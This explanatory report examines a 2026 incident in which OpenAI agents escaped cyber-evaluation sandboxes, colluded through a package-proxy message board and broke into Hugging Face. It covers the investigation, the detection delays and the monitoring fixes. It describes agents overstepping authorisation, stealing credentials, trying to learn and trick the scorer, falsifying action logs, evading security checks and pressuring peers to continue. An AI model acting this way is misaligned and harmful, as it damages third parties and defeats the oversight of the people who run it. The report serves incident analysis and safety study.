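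### How much of OpenAI's explanation holds up?

In July, the obvious motive was to steal the answers, because the agents had taken benchmark files. OpenAI's announcement said the model had looked for "secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation". That wording is also broad enough to cover the later findings, since it could include information about the scorer.

The narrower claim, that the agents were after solutions, is at best incomplete. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that many of them had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. The comparison with a student who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key would also have to change, because in the investigators' account the student already has the answers and breaks in to learn how the teacher catches cheaters.

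OpenAI did not fully adopt this account in August. In its technical report, it still said the models had attempted "finding or stealing the solution" at Hugging Face. In a shorter post the same day, it listed looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but also said that agents had continued the attack because of the check they imagined. METR and Redwood Research were more definite, telling Forlini in a statement that the main reason for the attack was "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it".

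The agents already had the answers and continued because of what they believed about the grader. To prevent a repeat, a developer would therefore need to do more than keep the answers somewhere safer, which might have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers. It would also need to change how its models respond when they think a grader will reject their work.

The evidence mostly supports OpenAI's description of a narrow goal. The agents' reasons for joining mostly trace back to ExploitGym, and the investigators did not list a wish to hurt Hugging Face among them. This is reassuring about what the agents wanted in July, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

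"Hyperfocused" is less accurate, because two-thirds of the sampled agents showed interest in credentials or infrastructure that might help the group, and many spent time on work that didn't advance their own tasks. OpenAI quoted one agent that recognized this, writing that it had been given an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

Some agents risked their own results. The group needed volunteers for experiments that could break an agent's environment or end its run, and often recruited agents that had little budget left or thought they were "poisoned". In one case, the others urged an agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run early so that the group could learn about the scorer. It eventually agreed, reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero.

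The agents' activity therefore ranged widely even though their goal was narrow. They did not know what would get them past the scorer, so almost any new access seemed potentially useful. For the company they broke into, it would have made little practical difference whether they were deliberately seeking power.

### Did the agents know they had no permission?

Redwood Research and METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. They found no agent that had concluded the attack on Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

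The investigators did not count how many agents hesitated. They reported that agents sometimes raised ethical concerns, but that these very rarely changed what the agents did. They described a few exceptions:

- One agent concluded that another was uploading malicious datasets and decided not to take part at all.
- One had a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but it continued to use other stolen credentials.
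- One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using email credentials it had found on the hijacked application at Modal. It asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied.

The agent that vetoed the email used the same name on the board as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the first working malicious dataset. It apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's servers. Still, the veto shows that one agent's objection could stop another agent.

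Agents could also pressure one another to continue. OpenAI described an agent that was about to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face. The agent recognized that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

The agents seem to have treated the group as an authority. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why these agents followed requests from strangers.

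They also searched all of their transcripts for agents that had considered warning a person. They found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents did so. Some thought reporting the problem was not their job. Others saw no way to do it, since no user was present during the test. One agent that found an exposed private key posted a warning on the message board instead.

The lack of a user only partly excuses the agents. They had internet access, and at least one was prepared to email a stranger about a dataset. The investigators found that even agents that wrote about having no way to report the problem didn't look for one.

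The agents aimed most of their concealment at automated systems. They often reasoned about how to get past security checks at both companies, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that the agents tried to avoid detection by people. In the clearest case, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code as temporary diagnostics. OpenAI also reported little evidence that agents had tried to mislead human reviewers.

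### How reliable are the findings?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked some of it by hand but had to trust much of it.

Sol was an awkward choice because it had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent it was studying. For example, its summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

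The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An analyst that makes excuses for the agents it studies would tend to miss deception, so the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is one of the less secure ones.

Agents had also falsified the record of what they did in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skillful alterations would have been harder to detect. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither document resolves the difference.

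An agent's written reasoning may not reveal its motive. A model can leave out something that influenced it, or give a reason that had little to do with what it did. The reasoning in this case can be taken fairly seriously because the agents wrote openly about cheating, and the investigators searched for attempts to fool the scorer by manipulating the reasoning and found none.

The agents' behavior also supports the main conclusion. They had the correct flags, but instead of submitting them, they spent days trying to understand the scorer and get around it. This would make little sense if they had only wanted answers.

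There is less evidence about what they would have done next, because the main coordinators' runs probably ended before they could submit anything. The investigators did not study in detail how other agents cheated when their time ran out.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI called the investigation independent. The investigators chose their own methods, and their findings on motive conflict with parts of OpenAI's account, so they did more than repeat what the company told them.

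OpenAI nevertheless had considerable control over what the investigators could study and publish. It set the dates and could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators had included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response.

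The investigators disclosed these terms themselves. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their frankness is helpful, but it confirms that depending on a company's goodwill can influence an investigation even without payment.

The terms also gave the investigators less access than METR has asked for. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data. The investigators could not run the internal research model or analyze its training data.

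The outside researchers still called the arrangement "an excellent precedent" for investigating misaligned behavior. OpenAI had given them unredacted transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers and provided more data when they showed that the first set was incomplete. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that OpenAI gave them access voluntarily.

Both views are reasonable. The investigators learned far more than outsiders could have from OpenAI's own publications, and they corrected the public explanation of the attack. But a company that volunteers for an investigation can decide which questions to leave out. The questions left out here included how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company handled its own investigation.

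## Who noticed the intrusion, and when

In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI described how a model had found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In the next sentence, it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure. A reader could easily conclude that the two companies caught the break-in independently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, a trade press report, repeated the two statements together.

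Hugging Face detected the intrusion. OpenAI had noticed unusual activity on its own systems several times since May, but it did not learn that its agents were responsible for the intrusion until July 20, a week after it ended.

### Reuters' report and the Black Hat talk

The delay became public on July 25, when Reuters published *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), citing people familiar with the investigation and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Its sources said OpenAI realized that its agent was behind the hack only after Hugging Face published its July 16 notice, at least a week after the first signs of trouble. The two companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20.

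An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies", but did not respond when Reuters asked her to describe them.

Three people told Reuters that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. One person said that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether either was linked to the Hugging Face attack.

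OpenAI gave its own account of the timing at Black Hat on August 5, where Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer, traced the problem back to May. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the organizers had asked the company to speak. OpenAI's technical report followed three weeks later, with exact times and some details that reflected less well on the company.

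### Warnings in May and June

The earliest sign in OpenAI's technical report dates from April 20, when an agent wrote a file to the package proxy. On May 8, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it couldn't open. It tried and failed to make the proxy fetch them, but stored a file there in the process.

Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note on the proxy asking other agents to upload it. More agents found notes like this and began writing their own, which created the first message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login to the proxy, so they did not have to hack anything to do this.

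On May 26, agents managed to reach the internet through the proxy. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not identify the team or say whether the team reported what it had seen.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), which covered the Black Hat talk, that staff "didn't notice for weeks" after the agents began colluding. This is roughly right if it means the two weeks between the first note and the internal team's observation. A much longer delay followed, during which some OpenAI staff already knew.

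On June 26, agents exploited a flaw in how the proxy renewed access tokens and created two accounts with administrator rights. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries connections across a network to see which machines and services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the proxy to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

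OpenAI did not explain this advice. One possible reason is that the activity looked normal, since port sweeps are a routine part of hacking and these agents were taking a hacking test. But the responders had already found that agents were communicating and moving through a shared server, and ExploitGym requires neither. They also seem to have missed the administrator accounts, which were less than a day old. Agents kept their access for another week, and by June 29 they were running their own commands on the proxy.

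### The July outage and the restart

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of the proxy knocked it offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. This time, responders found an unauthorized account and plugins that could run commands, which showed that agents had gained administrator-level control.

OpenAI took the proxy server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt proxy online early on July 6, with the known routes blocked, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online.

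Accounts differ on how much OpenAI understood when it made these repairs. After the Black Hat talk, Forlini wrote that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down, and Willison wrote in his timeline that OpenAI deleted the messages. But in its shorter August post, OpenAI wrote that the message board was lost as a side effect of rebuilding the proxy. It added that the leaders responsible for the response had not known about the board or the significance of the communication between agents.

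OpenAI's August version is probably more accurate, since it is more detailed and less flattering to the company. It also means information was not reaching the people who needed it. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on June 27 in a run of the same benchmark. Eight days later, the leaders handling a much more serious incident did not know about the board.

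OpenAI therefore fixed a software flaw without addressing the behavior that had led agents to exploit it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had solved the problem. It restarted the tests, still without chain-of-thought monitoring.

The restart was a clearer missed opportunity than the June 27 decision. By July 6, OpenAI had confirmed that agents in a test had taken over one of its servers, and it could have kept the tests off until it understood why. Stopping one run in June would not necessarily have prevented the same behavior in the next.

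### Twelve days without an alert

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the July 7 restart and July 19. In that time, agents escaped, spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face and took over the package proxy again. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Dalton said at Black Hat that staff did not realize there had been a second breakout until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it suspected its own agents at this point.

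Checking its own records would have been a sensible precaution for OpenAI after Hugging Face's notice, which described an attack by an autonomous agent running on an unknown model. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and less than two weeks earlier it had discovered that agents had compromised its proxy. The notice did not point specifically to OpenAI, since many other people could have been running agents capable of an attack. OpenAI did not say whether anyone checked its records before July 19.

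### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the answer came from an attack on OpenAI itself. On July 19, agents used a recently disclosed flaw in Linux to take control of a machine in the research environment and then moved to others. In a separate run, the Astra-related model regained administrator access to the proxy. The following times come from OpenAI's technical report:

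| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual requests involving accounts tied to the proxy |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud storage service |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine hosting the proxy |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on the proxy |
| 17:00 | An agent takes over the connections to a machine used in a CyberGym task |
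| 17:34 | An agent solves a CyberGym task in the intended way |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The tool raised the alarm at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in California, where OpenAI is based, more than two and a half hours before the first theft of secrets in this table. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alarm, and the agents made most of their recorded gains that day before then.

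The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not report that agents used them to interfere with the monitoring, but such access could have made a later attack harder to detect. Agents also set up public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed a small part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet.

Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 proxy repositories that agents had used to pass messages. OpenAI said none of this activity affected customer data.

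### How OpenAI identified its own agents

While investigating the July 19 attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' storage account on Organization 1. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 so that the company could replace them.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's proxy and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies had been investigating the same agents. Willison called this exchange his favorite detail in OpenAI's Black Hat account.

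Before the two companies spoke, Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose agents were behind it. OpenAI knew that its agents had obtained Hugging Face credentials but had not connected this to the break-in. OpenAI did not say whether Hugging Face could have recognized the proxy's name as OpenAI's at that point.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day it found the credentials and went public the next day. It might have connected the credentials to the intrusion even without the July 16 notice, since Hugging Face would still have known why it had replaced them. But the discovery depended on agents attacking OpenAI again and setting off an alarm. If they had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

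### Was the announcement accurate?

OpenAI said its security team discovered the activity "internally," which is accurate only for the unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. The statement is misleading about who detected the Hugging Face intrusion, and it leaves out Hugging Face's part in identifying the agents.

The main problem is the word "this", which in the announcement refers to the attack on Hugging Face's servers. But the July 19 alert was about the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's security team found evidence of the earlier activity while investigating that alert, so the statement has some basis. It would have been clearer if OpenAI had dated the alert and said that it came three days after Hugging Face's notice.

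OpenAI also credited Hugging Face's own detection in the next sentence, so it was not claiming to have stopped the attack. But it did not clarify the statement in its July 28 and July 29 updates, although Reuters had reported the delay by then.

Reuters' report holds up better, despite OpenAI's objection. The table compares its main claims with what OpenAI later published.

| Reuters' report of July 25 | OpenAI's later account |
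|---|---|
| The agent tried to escape around July 9 | Agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 |
| Staff found clues in internal logs on July 18 or 19 | A security tool raised an alert on July 19 |
| The companies first communicated about the hack around July 20 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, and about the stolen credentials on July 20 |
| OpenAI realized its role only after July 16 | OpenAI made the connection on July 20 |
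| An agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself | Agents left notes for one another from May onward |
| Earlier tests included disconnected monitoring systems | No mention in the technical report |

The July 17 inquiry may be one of the "inaccuracies", since it means the companies had been in touch about the hack before July 20. The date of the escape may be another. Neither affects Reuters' main finding that OpenAI was unaware of its role for days. Reuters put the delay at "at least a week", which understated how long there had been warning signs, because some OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in May.

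The claim about disconnected monitoring is still unconfirmed. OpenAI has neither explained nor specifically denied it.

### Could OpenAI have acted sooner?

OpenAI conceded in two documents published on the same day in August that it had missed chances to respond. In the technical report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter post, it wrote that they "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a mistake. It also acknowledged in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

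The June 27 decision can be criticized without hindsight. The responders already knew that agents were using the proxy to communicate and to move through the network. That was enough to show that the sandbox wasn't working as intended, even though the responders could not have known that agents would later attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's tools raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19. Part of the problem was that staff let the run continue after the first alert and restarted the tests soon after the second. Some critics thought OpenAI had hardly been watching. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told the Inquirer that AI companies "don't monitor what's happening" in their tests, which is too strong a claim about OpenAI given those alerts.

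Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made a more specific criticism that fits the evidence better. He told Forlini that companies like OpenAI could analyze their agents' logs, which "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". The agents' written reasoning would have shown what they were trying to do much more directly than the three alerts, which concerned network traffic, a failed server and unusual account activity.

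People could not have read all of the data. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used AI to help search more than 7 billion logs after the incident. That volume is a reason to use automated monitoring, which these tests lacked.

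OpenAI's technical report also omits an earlier incident from its account of what came before the break-in. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a group of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, but this does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew before July, so OpenAI may not have ignored a warning.

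### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claimed in both August documents that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

This is plausible. The agents often stated plainly what they were doing. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token." The METR and Redwood investigators found that agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but not of their reasoning. Agents also gave a monitor many opportunities to catch them, since they were on the internet for more than three days before they first obtained private files from Hugging Face.

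An alarm one day before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for some of the others affected. Agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application about 44 hours before they got into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not give the exact time of the simulated alarm or say which action would have triggered it.

The claim also comes from a test on July's records, and OpenAI had already adjusted its monitor to catch the behavior in them, so we should expect good results. Those results are weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an attack that looked different, or a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning. A better test would use incidents OpenAI had not used to improve the monitor.

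The monitor's false alarm rate, which is unpublished, also matters, especially at this scale. If the monitor wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand, a test with 30,000 agents would produce about 30 false alarms.

The alarm on June 27 did not lead to action, and OpenAI has since changed its rules to address this. Its system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

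The new rule is an improvement over what happened in June. The port sweep alert was real, so staff following the rule would have had to stop the run if the system had rated the alert as severe. On July 19, a 30-minute limit would have stopped the runs about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule's effect depends largely on which alerts OpenAI classes as severe, and when OpenAI published the technical report, it was still building the system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

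No outsider is known to have checked the monitoring claim. It fell outside the agreed scope of work for Redwood Research and METR, who did not see the technical report before publication. OpenAI did not say whether the claim was among the findings that CrowdStrike validated.

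## How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face had already cut off the agents when it published its first notice on July 16, but it did not yet know they were OpenAI's. It wrote that it had fixed the flaws the attacker used to get in, removed the attacker from its clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution.

Hugging Face was also working with outside forensic specialists and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Reuters later reported that the company had told the FBI. The FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked. After OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, The Record wrote that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

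Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and presented this as a precaution. The advice was more important than that suggests, because the agents had used tokens that users had exposed by accident.

### How Hugging Face detected the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from AI. Its security tools constantly produce alerts, most of them harmless, and a language model helps sort through them for signs of a real attack. In the first notice, the company credited this system with connecting several signals that together revealed the compromise.

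Hugging Face gave a less flattering account in its July 27 technical timeline. According to noze, the company acknowledged that several layers of its security had detected signs of the attack, but that it had failed to raise their priority or connect them while the attack was running. SANS, which trains security professionals, explained that the agents' early exploration produced signals that were each too weak to trigger an escalation.

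The two accounts are compatible if the system connected the signals, but later than it should have. Hugging Face also wrote in the first notice that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This suggests the alerts did not reach anyone quickly enough over the weekend of July 11.

It isn't clear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put the detection on July 11, the Saturday when agents first got in. But Hugging Face published its notice on a Thursday and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a later date. If the Journal's version is right, Hugging Face noticed the agents within a day but took two more days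 to remove them. In that time, the agents joined its private network and copied source code.

### The guess about the attacker's model

Hugging Face wrote in the first notice that it did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested it could be a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

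Both guesses were wrong. OpenAI was running its own models and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Most of the agents ran on a model that only OpenAI could have used.

Hugging Face's mistake was reasonable, since a person usually chooses the target when a company is attacked. It was closer to the truth when it wrote that the agents seemed to be built on a security research harness, because they were taking a test of hacking ability. It was also right that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, but wrong about the reason.

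### Why the commercial models refused

Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. It needed to know which credentials they had touched so that it could replace them. This was difficult because the agents had split up, encrypted and compressed much of their data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered once it could decode them. If the company had relied on that search alone, it could have left many stolen credentials working.

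Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models for the job, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the attack data, including any credentials in it, never left Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 helped decode the agents' data and build a tool for browsing their activity. Hugging Face wrote that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days.

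Hugging Face did not name the commercial models in its first notice. Tom's Hardware identified them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face named Opus and Fable in the technical timeline, where it wrote that they had "refused a large part of that work", which implies that they did some of it. According to noze, Hugging Face complained that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

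Some coverage credited GLM-5.2 with helping to stop the attack, but in its first notice Hugging Face mentioned the model only in connection with analyzing the logs. The company also did not say how much time it had lost to the refusals. GLM-5.2 was evidently good enough for the job, but the episode doesn't show how well Opus or Fable would have done it without their safeguards.

### Did safeguards help the attacker?

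Hugging Face wrote of the refusals, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sharing its experience with the providers. The refusals could support an argument that safeguards mainly hinder defenders, since the attacker had none and Hugging Face kept running into them, but the company did not go that far.

Later findings support Hugging Face's caution. The METR and Redwood investigators thought OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The same kind of safeguard that obstructed Hugging Face's investigation might therefore have prevented much of the attack.

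Filters have difficulty distinguishing investigators from attackers because they classify requests mostly by content, and an investigator's request can contain exactly the same code as an attacker's. One remedy is vetted access for security teams, which OpenAI offered Hugging Face through its trusted access program.

The offer did not solve the problem Hugging Face had described, because OpenAI's program has no effect on Anthropic's models, which were the ones that refused. Neither Forlini nor Tom's Hardware included a response from Anthropic in their articles about the refusals.

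Hugging Face instead recommended that defenders choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. SANS agreed, writing, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A team that hasn't already been approved for vetted access may not have time to apply during an attack. Even with approval, it would have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models for this investigation, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it.

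A reader commenting on the first notice asked whether organizations with much less computing power than Hugging Face could also run a model locally. Another replied that GLM-5.2 could run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines. Many companies may be able to afford those, but they would still need people who know how to set up the model and check its results.

### Delangue's case for openness

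Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was conciliatory when OpenAI came forward. He said on July 21 that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, which leaves open whether OpenAI had been careless. He also joked that he was flying to San Francisco for "a little chat with that 'rogue agent'", according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

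OpenAI's announcement quoted Delangue as saying the incident proved that AI safety has to be solved in the open, with broad access to AI for defenders. The need for openness and the need for broad access are separate claims that require different evidence.

The first is that companies should share information about safety failures. The incident supports this well, since the two companies identified the attacker only when they compared their findings.

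The second is that capable models should be widely available. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 is evidence that open-weight models can help defenders. Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, told NPR that the attack had reinforced his belief in wide access to them. But *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a concern that open-weight models will soon match the ones that carried out the attack. Users can sometimes remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The incident doesn't show that these models would help defenders more than attackers.

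### Wolf and the dates

Neither company had given the public a clear timeline by the end of the week of OpenAI's announcement. Forlini (2026) reported on July 24, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that others in the industry wanted a fuller account.

Wolf provided some of the missing information by speaking on the record to Reuters, for its report on OpenAI's delay, and to the Wall Street Journal, which dated the attack on Hugging Face to July 11. Unnamed sources provided other details, including some of the dates. The companies' detailed timelines later confirmed the July 11 date.

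Wolf also told the Journal that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell. His description fits what investigators later learned about the agents' goals, but it understates what the agents took. They stole credentials and private source code, which would be valuable to a criminal even if the agents only wanted them for a test.

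In a BBC interview quoted in *Chinese Open Source Models* (2026), Wolf called the incident "a wake up call" and predicted that this type of cyberattack would become one of the most common. One attack that began in a company's test with reduced safeguards is weak evidence of how often others will happen, though his prediction may prove right.

### The request for traces and $100 million

Delangue asked for more on July 25. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), he wrote on X that he had met OpenAI executives and made several requests. Two of them got most of the attention:

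- **The traces.** Delangue wanted OpenAI to release the records of what the agents had done so that "the entire research community" could study them.
- **Computing power.** He wanted OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of it so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defenses using both open and closed models.

Hugging Face had not sued, and TechSpot noted that Delangue was asking for computing power rather than cash. That makes The Next Web's description of the request as a bill a little misleading. Delangue wanted the computing power for outside developers, although Hugging Face would also have benefited from their work in its community.

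OpenAI posted its own statement on X the same day. It acknowledged many questions about the incident and repeated that it was conducting a thorough review, but did not accept either request. OpenAI still had not publicly committed to either when The Next Web published its article a few days later.

In August, OpenAI let the METR and Redwood investigators publish some extracts from the agents' transcripts and included others in its own reports. This was much more than it had released in July, but far less than the public release Delangue wanted. The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report covers its own infrastructure, monitoring, model alignment and incident response, but not computing power for outside defenders.

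The investigators' work is good evidence that the traces were worth asking for. In the technical timeline, Hugging Face wrote that it believed the entire intrusion was an attempt to steal test solutions. The company had the agents' commands but not most of their written reasoning. The investigators, who could read that reasoning, reached a different conclusion.

OpenAI also had legitimate reasons not to publish everything. The traces contained stolen credentials and working attacks on other companies' software. The Next Web added a commercial reason, that complete traces would show competitors how OpenAI's models behave without safeguards. OpenAI could have removed the credentials and waited for the flaws to be fixed, but doing this reliably would have been hard because each transcript ran to millions of tokens.

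The $100 million request is harder to assess because Delangue's public case for it was brief. He wrote that the "first autonomous agent cyberattack" deserved "an unprecedented response". The Next Web noted that some security researchers instead blamed how OpenAI configured the test, and argued that if they were right, OpenAI would owe an apology rather than a fund.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because OpenAI has more responsibility for the harm if its own mistakes caused the break-in. The cause matters more for what the money should pay for. A general fund for cyber defense makes sense if many companies will soon face similar attacks, while compensating Hugging Face for its costs would respond more directly to a single company's error. Delangue did not explain how he arrived at $100 million.

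Hugging Face also stood to gain commercially if people accepted Delangue's arguments, though that doesn't make them wrong. On July 27, the AI chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies developing open-source AI tools for cyber defense. Hugging Face was a founding member and OpenAI was not. By September 3, Fortune (2026) was reporting on Nvidia's $13 billion acquisition of Hugging Face and describing open-weight models as an important future source of revenue for Nvidia.

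### Publishing the technical timeline

Hugging Face released its technical timeline on the same day as Nvidia's announcement. The timeline lists Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira, Christophe Rannou and "raphael g" as its authors. OpenAI also contributed to it.

Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it released the details "because the technique matters more than the incident." Other defenders could use the details to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems. Hugging Face also published an interactive replay of the intrusion, which shows representative commands and how the agents moved from one system to another. The company removed or disguised working credentials, internal hostnames and other sensitive details.

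Hugging Face acknowledged that it had failed to connect the alerts and that a setup error had given one shared account full administrator rights across several clusters. It wrote that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. It recommended that defenders prioritize measures including credentials that expire quickly and strict isolation for AI evaluations.

Hugging Face had to correct the timeline several times in the first days after publishing it. A post by skybrian (2026) on the discussion site Tildes, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, preserves some of the earlier wording. There, the agents' outside base was on "a third-party provider's infrastructure". In the version Schneier quoted on August 3, "a user of" the provider was hosting it, which makes clearer that the provider, Modal, was not at fault. Hugging Face also corrected its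 statements about ExploitGym's maintainers and the benchmark files. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company changed how it described the length of the attack as well.

These corrections mattered because the first version could have damaged innocent people's reputations. They did not change the main account of how the agents got in.

### Comparison with OpenAI's updates

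Forlini printed out the timeline, which ran to 23 pages, and contrasted it with the seven bullet points OpenAI added to its announcement the next day.

| | Hugging Face's technical timeline | OpenAI's July 28 and 29 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 23 printed pages | Nine bullet points |
| Named authors | Four | None |
| Timing of the attack | First and last recovered actions, to the minute | None |
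| Package proxy | Not named | Named as Artifactory |
| Other affected services | One outside base | Four accounts on four services |
| Corrections | Changes to the text itself | Notes above the original text |

Hugging Face was more open than OpenAI about how the attack unfolded. But OpenAI disclosed two important details that Hugging Face had not: the name of the proxy software, Artifactory, and the number of outside accounts involved. Other companies using Artifactory needed the name to know that they should install JFrog's fixes.

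The two companies were also in different positions. Hugging Face was describing an attack on itself and could reconstruct much of it from records it already had. OpenAI still had to search the activity of tens of thousands of agents and notify other affected services, and it had more reason to worry about legal liability. This explains why OpenAI's updates were incomplete, but not why they included no dates. It already knew some, such as July 20, when it connected its agents to the break-in.

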